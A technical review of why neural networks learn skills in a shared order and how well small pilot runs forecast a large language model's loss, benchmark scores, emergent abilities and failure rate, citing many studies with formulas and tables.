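The network learns broad distinctions first because more of the data support them. The last two patterns are equally strong, so only the starting weights can determine which one it learns sooner. If one starts at twice the value of the other, it reaches half strength 0.35τ earlier.

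A fixed order can also produce shared mistakes. After the network learns the first pattern, its prediction that the salmon flies is 0.25, since one item in four flies. The prediction rises to 0.5 after the second pattern, since one animal in two flies, and falls to 0 only when the network learns to tell the salmon from the canary. Saxe and colleagues found this rise and fall in their own version of the example and compared it to children's temporary false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

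Every run that learns the patterns in this order will make the same temporary error. A similar effect might explain why Chang and colleagues' five GPT-2 runs got worse at predicting the same tokens, although language models are highly nonlinear.

### From one saddle point to the next

A saddle point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall in some direction. Setting all weights to zero gives one such point. A network with tiny initial weights starts near it and makes little progress until one pattern has grown large enough to affect the loss noticeably. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, propose that training then moves from saddle to saddle, adding one pattern each time. The loss plateaus at each saddle and then drops suddenly.

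They proved only the first step, in the limit of vanishingly small initial weights. The proof requires one pattern to be stronger than all the others. For networks with more than three weight layers, it shows that the result holds with a probability of at least one half. The later steps are a conjecture that their simulations support.

In this limit, every seed follows the same path except for a rotation of the hidden layers, so two runs would go through the same predictions in the same order, but their individual neurons would not match.

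The time at which a run leaves the first saddle is less predictable. As the scale $\alpha$ of the initial weights shrinks, this time grows like $-\ln\alpha$ with two weight layers and like $\alpha^{-(L-2)}$ with $L > 2$ layers. Halving the initial weights therefore adds a fixed delay with two layers, but doubles the time with three and quadruples it with four. In simulations with ten seeds, differences between seeds shrank as the networks became wider.

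The initial weights also have to be small. With larger initial weights, a wide linear network starts close to a good solution and far from any saddle, and its loss falls without plateaus.

### Neurons that wait their turn

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, extended this picture to some nonlinear networks with two layers. At first every neuron is dormant, with weights too small to affect the output. Training then alternates between two steps:

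1. Each dormant neuron turns towards inputs that would help correct the network's current errors, and slowly grows. The first to reach a certain size becomes active.
2. The active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling. The remaining errors determine which neuron grows fastest in the next round.

How useful a neuron is at a given moment depends on

$$U_i = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\langle f_i(x),\, r(x)\rangle\big]$$

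where $f_i(x)$ is the neuron's output and $r(x)$ the difference between the correct output and the network's output. Because $r$ depends only on the data and the active neurons, all seeds tend to learn the most useful feature next.

A neuron's initial size affects when it becomes active. A neuron of initial size $m$ has to accumulate a usefulness of $-\ln m$ if its output is a product of two weights, and $1/m - 1$ if it is a product of three. Reducing $m$ from 0.01 to 0.005 raises the requirement from 4.6 to 5.3 in the first case and from 99 to 199 in the second. The simplified attention heads that Kunin and colleagues studied fall in the second case, because they multiply query, key and value weights. The timing of attention heads might therefore depend more on the seed than the formula for linear networks suggests. Having many heads should reduce this effect, since the timing depends only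 on whichever head becomes active first.

Kunin and colleagues also derived an order for modular addition. Their network learned frequencies from the strongest to the weakest in the vector that encodes the numbers. In one experiment, this vector contained three frequencies with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order. In the theory, halving a frequency's strength makes the minimum wait before the network learns it about eight times as long. In the usual encoding, which gives each number its own input, all frequencies are equally strong, so the theory doesn't predict which ones the network will learn first. This is consistent with Nanda and colleagues' finding that networks trained from different seeds learned different frequencies.

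This theory is proven to match ordinary training only for a very simple kind of linear network. Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that real loss curves often have no visible steps. A smooth average could still hide many small steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work that found such hidden steps by splitting a language model's loss into groups of examples. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) extends the analysis of the first saddle to deep nonlinear networks.

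### Simple statistics first

Researchers noticed a shared order of learning in image classifiers before they had a good explanation for it. *Let's Agree to Agree* (Hacohen et al., 2019) reported that neural networks learn to classify the examples in real datasets in a similar order, but that order alone does not explain why some images are easier to learn than others.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, suggest that networks first use simple statistics of their inputs. They analysed a single neuron that learns to separate two classes. Its output depends on $\lambda$, a weighted sum of the inputs, and they expanded its gradient in powers of $\lambda$. The first term contains only the difference between the classes' average inputs. The next term adds how pairs of inputs vary together, and more complicated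 correlations appear only in later terms. The first terms dominate while $\lambda$ is small.

Refinetti and colleagues then trained a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10 and on three imitations of it, always from the same initial weights. They tested every version on real photographs:

| Training images | Steps for which accuracy matched training on real images |
|---|---|
| Noise with the right averages and pairwise correlations for each class | About 50 |
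| Images from generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator | About 1,000 |
| Images from a more realistic diffusion model | About 2,000 |

For the first 50 steps, then, the real photographs taught the network nothing that suitably structured noise could not.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training on real data and testing on imitations. They also proved that n-gram frequencies in text are the equivalent of averages and correlations in images, so language models follow the same tendency when they shift from single words to longer sequences. But their argument for why networks should learn simpler statistics first is only a heuristic, so the case for language models rests mainly on experiments.

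They generated one set of texts from word frequencies alone and another from the frequencies of word pairs, then measured the Pythia models' loss on each. The loss reached its early low point on the word-frequency texts first and on the word-pair texts later, both between about steps 64 and 256. It then rose until about step 1,000 as the models' predictions fit real text more closely, and fell again, apparently because the models had learned to pick up a text's statistics from its context.

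These experiments used ten seeds at 14, 70 and 160 million parameters and five at 410 million, and the seed had very little effect on the curves. Belrose and colleagues also trained new 14- and 70-million-parameter models with a warm-up of 14,300 steps, a tenth of the run. The longer warm-up did not consistently change the overall shape of the curves. This is the most direct evidence that the earliest stages do not merely reflect a shared learning-rate schedule. The stages may still have moved to different steps, because the finding concerns only the shape of the curves.

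The data can also change how long a network takes to move from simple statistics to complex ones. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a small network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace. The network first used correlations between pairs of pixels and only later used the information that encodes edges.

They then analysed a single neuron for which only the second kind of information was useful. When the $N$-dimensional inputs had no pairwise correlations, the neuron needed more than about $N^3$ examples, or a million for $N = 100$. With pairwise correlations like those in natural images, the number needed can grow only slightly faster than $N$, even though these correlations do not help separate the classes. A network can therefore learn two datasets in the same order but with very different gaps between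 stages.

### Skills that depend on other skills

In another group of theories, the order comes from prerequisites. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) studies networks that receive $d$ random inputs, only a few of which affect the correct answer. If each input $z_i$ is either 1 or −1, the function that gives the correct answer is a sum of products of inputs. The function's "leap" is the largest number of new inputs the network must discover at once when it learns these products in the best possible order.

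| Function | Leap | Approximate steps for $d = 100$, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 1 | 100 |
| $z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 4 | 1,000,000 |

In the first function, $z_1$ by itself helps predict the answer, so the network soon starts to use it. Once it does, the term $z_1z_2$ lets it learn to use $z_2$, and so on. In the second function, no input is useful without the other three, so the network has to find all four together. Adding easier terms to a task can therefore make its hardest term much faster to learn.

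Abbe and colleagues conjectured that the number of steps grows like $d^{\,k-1}$ for a leap of $k$, or like $d$ for a leap of 1. They proved a version of this for two-layer networks under a modified training procedure, in cases where the leaps grow during training. In a simulation with ordinary training, a network learned four terms of increasing length in the expected order.

Prerequisites do not always determine a complete order. For $z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_3$, the network should learn the first term before the others, but $z_2$ and $z_3$ are equally easy to discover after that. The initial weights could determine which comes next.

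Liu, Sun and colleagues found that language models usually learn simple tasks before the chained tasks that combine them, which fits the theory. The exceptions suggest that a model does not always need to first learn the components a human would identify in a task.

### Frequent skills first

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's abilities consist of many separate skills, which it learns from the most to the least frequently useful. They assume that the $k$-th skill is useful for a share of examples

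$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

and that the time needed to learn a skill may be proportional to $1/p_k$. Each skill appears suddenly, but the total loss falls smoothly because the model learns different skills at different times.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits, out of 100, was odd or even. With $\alpha = 0.4$, networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The evidence about seeds is limited, because they used the same seed for every run in which they varied the amount of data. They got noisier results when they varied the size of the network, and they suggest that initialization may influence which skills a network learns.

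The formula also implies that the order should be much less stable for rare skills. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the second skill takes 2.6 times as long as the first, but the 101st takes only 1.4% longer than the 100th. If a seed delayed the second skill by 8%, the typical spread that Kataria found in grokking times, it would still come second, but the same delay would put the 100th skill behind the next five. This may partly explain why language models with different seeds disagree most about rare words.

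The theory is hard to test on language models because there is no agreed list of skills. For most tokens, the loss of the Pythia models improved at several model sizes rather than one. Michaud and colleagues infer that predicting such a token requires many skills. They may be right, but this explanation is hard to disprove because a sum of enough small steps can approximate almost any curve.

The timing is more doubtful than the order. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) argues that a skill's learning time is inversely proportional to its frequency only with plain gradient descent. Adam, which most language models use, rescales small gradients and so may speed up the learning of rare skills. In the paper's alternative "Domino" model, the number of skills learned grows in proportion to training time. The 100th skill is therefore learned after 100 times as much training as the first, compared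 with about 630 times in Michaud and colleagues' model. The paper does not claim that the Domino model fully describes real training.

### When two solutions fit equally well

In the linear networks described above, runs that train for long enough end up computing the same function. This cannot explain why Qin and colleagues' small transformers learned competing grammatical rules. A slight change to the equation can. Suppose that two cues predict the answer equally well in every training example, and that the network learns amounts $a_1$ and $a_2$ of them:

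$$\tau\frac{da_i}{dt} = 2a_i(s - a_1 - a_2)$$

Both amounts grow at the same relative rate, so the ratio between them never changes. If they start at 0.0001 and 0.0004 and $s = 1$, they end at 0.2 and 0.8. A second run with the starting values swapped ends at 0.8 and 0.2. The sum $a_1 + a_2$ follows the original equation in both runs, so their training losses are identical at every step. But the two trained networks rely mainly on different cues, so they will give different answers when the cues conflict.

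A third layer of weights makes the outcome far more extreme. The amounts above correspond to initial weights of 0.01 and 0.02. If each cue depends on a product of three such weights, the cue with the larger weights gets more than 99.999% of the total. A modest difference between seeds can therefore lead to nearly all-or-nothing outcomes, even though the loss curves look much the same.

The seed matters less when the data favour one cue. In the two-layer version, if both amounts start at 0.001 but the first grows 1.5 times as fast, they end at about 0.91 and 0.09. Qin and colleagues' transformers behaved similarly, although many of them also switched between rules during training, which cannot happen in these equations.

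### Timing in language models

None of these theories gives the step at which a language model should reach a particular stage. The formula for linear networks needs a strength and a starting value for each pattern, and it is unclear how to measure either for a skill such as copying a name. The leap theory omits constants, which could change its predictions by a large factor. Kunin and colleagues' method gives specific times, but only for two-layer networks. Aoyama and colleagues' formula for induction heads does predict a step, but they obtained it by fitting trained models.

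Ratios of learning times may be easier to predict than the times themselves, because unknown constants that affect all skills equally cancel out. Word pairs would make a good test, since researchers can count how often each occurs. If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, a model should take ten times as long to learn a pair that occurs one-tenth as often as an otherwise similar pair. A much smaller ratio would suggest that Adam reduces the disadvantage of rare pairs.

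Chang and colleagues found a strong correlation between a token's frequency and when GPT-2 learns it, which supports a frequency-based order. This does not establish the ratio of learning times, because the same correlation could occur whether rare tokens take twice as long as common ones or ten times as long. A falling learning rate could also distort the ratio by delaying the rarest pairs.

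## What pilot runs can say about a single large run

Theory can't predict when a language model will learn particular things, so developers who want to forecast a large run first train pilots, which are smaller or shorter runs with a similar recipe. Final loss is the easiest thing to predict from pilots, and benchmark scores are harder. Rare abilities and failures are the hardest, because they may never appear in a handful of pilots.

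### Final loss

To forecast loss, developers fit a curve to their pilots and extend it. A common choice is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation and $L_\infty$ the loss that no amount of it can get below.

*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tested such forecasts on existing runs, using 221 models with up to 4 billion parameters to predict the losses of 24 larger ones. The average error was 1.34% for a power law and 0.79% for a more flexible formula. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports smaller errors for models of particle-physics data. Its five test models used up to 113 times as much computation as the largest pilot, and their losses were within 0.66% of the forecasts.

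A 1% error in the forecast loss can correspond to a large difference in computation. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, the floor is 1.7 and $\alpha$ is 0.15. A forecast of 1.98 is only 1% too low, but the model would need about 1.6 times as much computation to reach it.

Tests on finished runs also let researchers try several formulas and prefer the one that works best. Announcing the forecast before training avoids this problem. Marin, an open language-model project, did this for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token, and predicted a loss of 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The actual loss was lower, which is better, but the difference is still a forecasting error, and one run isn't enough to tell how much of it was due to the seed.

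Forecasts become less certain further from the pilots, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) illustrates with simulated runs. If the floor is known, the fit is a straight line in logarithms, and the standard error of the forecast is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}$$

Here $x$ is the logarithm of the large run's computation, the $x_i$ are the corresponding logarithms for the $n$ pilots, and $\sigma$ is the noise in each pilot. With four pilots, each using ten times as much computation as the last, the error is 1.2σ for a run that uses ten times as much computation as the largest pilot and 2.1σ for one that uses a thousand times as much.

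In practice, developers also have to estimate the floor. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared scaling laws fitted to separate samples of runs with 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws gave similar predictions near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied widely, so their long-range forecasts did too.

Forecasts also depend on tuning. When Lourie and colleagues tried only four random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, at each model size, they could not see a scaling law. With 256 combinations, they found a law that was accurate up to 268 million parameters, eight times the size of the largest pilot. If data grow in proportion to model size, that is about 64 times the computation, not far from the factor of 113 in the physics study. So there is decent evidence for forecasts over a roughly hundredfold increase in computation, provided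 that developers tune both the pilots and the large run well.

### Choosing between training recipes

Developers often need to know only which of two recipes will work better at full size. Magnusson and colleagues tested whether small models can predict this, using the 25 data recipes of DataDecide, which form 300 pairs. They ranked the recipes by the benchmark scores of small models and checked the ranking against the average scores of three seeds at 1 billion parameters. Models with 150 million parameters, which took about 2% as much compute to train, picked the better recipe in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

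Eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several model sizes did no better than ranking the recipes at one size with the same amount of computation. This is a little surprising, because a ranking at one size cannot predict that one recipe will overtake another. The fitted curves often crossed, but Magnusson and colleagues found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

Some of the mistakes may come from noise in the large runs. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points for some recipes on most tasks. Suppose one recipe is 2 points better on average than another, and both have this standard deviation. If each recipe had a single full-size run, the better one would score higher only 76% of the time, so even a perfect forecast of their average scores would disagree with the result 24% of the time. With three runs of each, the better recipe would have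 the higher average 89% of the time.

How well small models predict the winner also depends on the benchmark and metric. On ARC Easy, a set of science questions, they predicted it with 100,000 times less computation than the target. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were barely informative until the 1-billion-parameter runs were themselves under way. On two programming benchmarks, the small models were too weak for their accuracy to be informative, but comparing the probability they gave to correct answers identified the winner about 80% of the time. Using this probability instead of accuracy did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

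Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* found that overall scores were moderately predictable from computation and that scores on individual tasks were less so. One reason is that tasks respond differently to scale. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that some tasks improve steadily, others level off and a few get worse, and they argue that no simple formula fits them all.

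### Ten runs with 7 billion parameters

The best evidence on how much benchmark scores vary between large runs is in Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models at Meta on 210 billion tokens, changing only the initialization, and saved 21 checkpoints of each. In this table, the standard deviation between seeds is averaged over the checkpoints. The sampling error is the standard error due to the limited number of questions, calculated from the paper's 95% confidence intervals.

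| Benchmark | Mean final score (%) | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Sampling error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval (exams) | 23.4 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4.1 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| HellaSwag (completing passages) | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
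| HumanEval (programming) | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| MMLU, standard format | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, cloze format | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 16.4 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.9 | 0.41 | 1.02 |
| SIQA (social common sense) | 46.7 | 0.55 | 1.13 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 42.7 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

On most of these tests, the result of one run predicts the results of the others well. The two tests with the largest spread, COPA and HumanEval, have only 100 and 164 questions. Madaan and colleagues kept the data order fixed, but if the results for image classifiers carry over, varying it too would have added little to the spread.

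If a model's mistakes on different questions were unrelated, the standard deviation between seeds could not exceed the sampling error. It is clearly larger on BIG-Bench Hard, MATH and standard MMLU, so the runs must differ on many questions at once. Some runs may be better than others. They may also have different biases, such as favouring one answer letter. Biases are the more likely explanation for MMLU, because the models scored close to the 25% they would get by guessing.

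MMLU also shows how ten consistent pilots can lead to a confident but wrong forecast. In the standard format, the prompt lists four lettered options and the model answers with a letter. All ten models were still near chance on this format after 210 billion tokens. Madaan and colleagues then trained a model with 13 billion parameters for longer, and its score jumped at around 800 billion tokens, which extending the pilots' flat curve would not have predicted. Scores in the cloze format were a better guide. This format leaves the options out of the prompt and counts the option whose text the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Cloze scores rose steadily in the small models, and they correlated at 0.92 with standard scores across 70 trained models.

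Madaan and colleagues recommend continuous metrics, such as the probability of the correct answer, because their mean scores are much larger relative to the variation between seeds. But a metric can have a high ratio without measuring ability. On standard MMLU, the ratio was 348 for the continuous metric, although the models could barely do the task. Comparing the noise with the differences between recipes, as Magnusson and colleagues did, is a better test.

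### Effects that change sign with the seed

Researchers also use pilot runs to test changes to a training recipe, and the conclusion can depend on the seed. Two teams studied pre-pretraining, in which a model is briefly trained on an artificial language, such as sequences of matching brackets, before it is trained on ordinary text.

*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) measured whether pre-pretraining on an artificial language helped models with 253 to 884 million parameters reach a given loss sooner. For the smallest models, it tested 48 combinations of natural language, artificial language and tokenizer, with three seeds each. Pre-pretraining helped all three seeds in 20 combinations and hurt all three in 6. In the other 22, whether it helped depended on the seed, so a researcher with one run could have reported either result.

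Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, found much more stable effects at 3 billion parameters. Three ordinary runs averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% on ten benchmarks, and pre-pretraining added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Its effect on BLiMP, the test of grammatical judgement, was −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9 points. BLiMP scores were around 80% in every run, but the small difference between runs with and without pre-pretraining changed sign.

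The greater stability of the 3-billion-parameter models may not be due to their size, because they also had batches with 32 times as many tokens and trained on 32 times as much text. The teams measured different things too. Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged ten benchmarks over several checkpoints, which removes a lot of noise.

Three seeds are also too few to establish that variation is small. The three averages have a standard deviation of 0.25 points. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.13 to about 1.6 points.

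A single checkpoint can mislead too. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured the effect on BLiMP for 12 combinations of model size and training text. In six of them, the effect at the last checkpoint had a different sign from the average effect over the second half of training. In a longer run with pre-pretraining, the BLiMP score fell from 79.5% to 64.4% between 84 and 100 billion tokens, while the ten-benchmark average rose by 2.3 points. They trained only one such run, so it is unclear whether the fall was specific to that seed.

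### The order and timing of stages

Pilot runs should be reasonably good at predicting the order in which a large model learns skills, judging by the rankings that Liu, Sun and colleagues compared. Timing is riskier to predict, and the risk depends on the structure. According to the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, pilots with the same batch size and context length as the large run could predict when its induction heads form. A similar prediction for first-token heads could be badly wrong, because these heads became common at very different times in models of similar size.

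Developers could test such forecasts the way Marin tested its loss forecast. They would train a few small models with the large run's batch size, context length and warm-up, then announce the step at which they expect the heads to form. The pilots would need very little compute because they could stop after the first few thousand steps.

### Abilities that have not appeared yet

An ability that every pilot lacks gives developers no curve to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way round this for some tasks. Their method has three steps:

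1. Take checkpoints of a small model that is still close to chance on the task.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on different numbers of examples of the task. Fine-tuned models start to succeed at a higher pretraining loss than models that see only a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning examples move this point further.
3. Model how the point moves, then extrapolate back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

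For a model with pretraining loss $L$, fine-tuned on $D$ examples, they fitted

$$\text{performance} = A\max\big(E(D) - L,\ 0\big) + B, \qquad E(D) = k(\log D)^{a} + C$$

where $E(D)$ is the loss at which performance begins to rise and the other letters are constants.

Snell and colleagues fitted these formulas to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted point was within 0.1 nats of the true one. They then left out the later checkpoints to find how early the method worked. It needed about a quarter as much computation as the first successful model for MMLU and GSM8K, and about half as much for CommonsenseQA and the grammar test CoLA.

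These results are useful, but 0.1 nats is a wide margin. In a separate forecast for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, Snell and colleagues put the threshold about 0.15 nats below the loss of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They estimated that a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach it (range 250 to 500 billion). At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats could change the required size by a factor of more than two. Meta never released a Llama 2 model large enough to check the forecast.

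The method assumes that models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities. Bimodal outcomes would break this assumption, and Snell and colleagues could not check for them across seeds because they had only one run of each size. Developers also have to think of an ability before they can fine-tune for it, so they cannot use the method to predict one that nobody expected.

### How many clean pilots are enough

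Suppose that a fraction $f$ of runs with a given recipe fail, independently of one another. The probability that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $f$ after $n$ clean runs is the value that makes this probability 5%:

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten pilot runs without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as one in four, though that is the worst case. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the eleventh run has a 1 in 12 chance of failing, or about 8%. The same formulas apply to rare abilities. If an ability appears in 10% of runs, three seeds have a 73% chance of missing it.

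Even when some pilot runs fail, the failure rate is still very uncertain. Two of the ten PolyPythias runs with 410 million parameters were outliers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56%. None of the 40 runs at the four smaller sizes was an outlier, so the 95% upper bound on their failure rate is 7%, if all four sizes have the same rate. Someone with only those 40 runs might have felt safe going one size up. If two outliers fell at random among all 50 runs, there would be a 4% chance that both were at the largest size and an 18% chance that both were at the same size, whichever it was. This is weak evidence that the larger models were less stable.

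These figures all describe runs of the same kind. Applying them to a larger model also requires assuming that its failure rate is no higher, which the pilots cannot test. The pilots may also be shorter than the main run. If a failure is equally likely at every step, 59 clean pilots that are each a tenth as long as the main run amount to 5.9 full-length runs. The upper bound on the main run's failure probability is then 40% instead of 5%, even if size makes no difference.

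Pilots that resemble the main run take a lot of compute. If data grow in proportion to model size, a run at an eighth of the size uses 1/64 of the large run's compute, so 59 such pilots would nearly double the total. At one thirty-second of the size, 59 pilots would use only 6% as much compute as the large run, but they would be less informative about the large model.

### Whether larger models vary less

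Two findings suggest that large runs are more alike than small ones. In the PolyPythias, predictions from different seeds generally agree more in larger models. Lourie and colleagues also found that larger models are less sensitive to training settings. As models grew from 4 million to 134 million parameters, the share of random combinations of settings that came close to the best loss rose from 8% to 28%. Larger models might also be less sensitive to the seed, but this is only an analogy, because Lourie and colleagues did not measure how seed sensitivity changes with size.

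However, a large run can do things that no pilot did. The jump on standard MMLU is an example, although that model was both larger and trained for longer. Training failures can also appear first in the largest models, which often forces developers to change the recipe. Yamaguchi and colleagues lowered the learning rate at 7 billion parameters to keep training stable, so their smaller models were not exact pilots for that run.

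Both arguments can be right because they concern different abilities. The addition and counting experiments of Zhao, Qin and colleagues suggest that a model can be large enough to learn one skill with almost any seed but still need a lucky seed to learn a harder one. If abilities generally behave like this, a frontier model's newest abilities are the most likely to depend on its seed, and pilot runs are least informative about them.

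### Cheaper substitutes for a second large run

A partial substitute is to continue the run several times from a checkpoint, with a new data order each time. Five such branches over the last tenth of a run take half as much compute as the full run. They show how much the outcome depends on the remaining randomness, and whether a sudden change was an accident. They probably understate the differences between independent runs, because Kwok and colleagues found that early in training, image classifiers become much less sensitive to small disturbances. Branching sooner would capture more of the variation but take more compute.

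Running several seeds at a medium size can reveal variation from the start of training. Yamaguchi and colleagues lacked the budget to repeat every experiment, so they repeated the one that mattered most to their conclusions. This is sensible, but the number of seeds matters as much as the size of the model. With three seeds, the true standard deviation could be from half to six times the measured one. With ten, the range is about 0.7 to 1.8 times. Ten seeds at a smaller size may therefore be a better use of the budget than three at a larger one, at least for abilities that the smaller model already has.

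The early part of the large run can also help predict its outcome. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) reports that one can generally estimate a model's final loss about a third of the way through training. Stopping then, if the predicted loss is too high, would save most of the computation. Comparing the loss curve with those of the pilots, as in supercollapse, might reveal a problem even sooner. The training maps of the PolyPythias, by contrast, gave reliable forecasts only near the end of training.

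Dense checkpoints from the large run show whether it followed the timetable from the pilots, though not what another seed would have done. They are most useful in the first few thousand steps, when n-gram predictions and induction heads develop. Saving them requires little beyond storage. Without them, a developer would have to repeat the start of training to recover those stages, and the repeat might not follow the same path.
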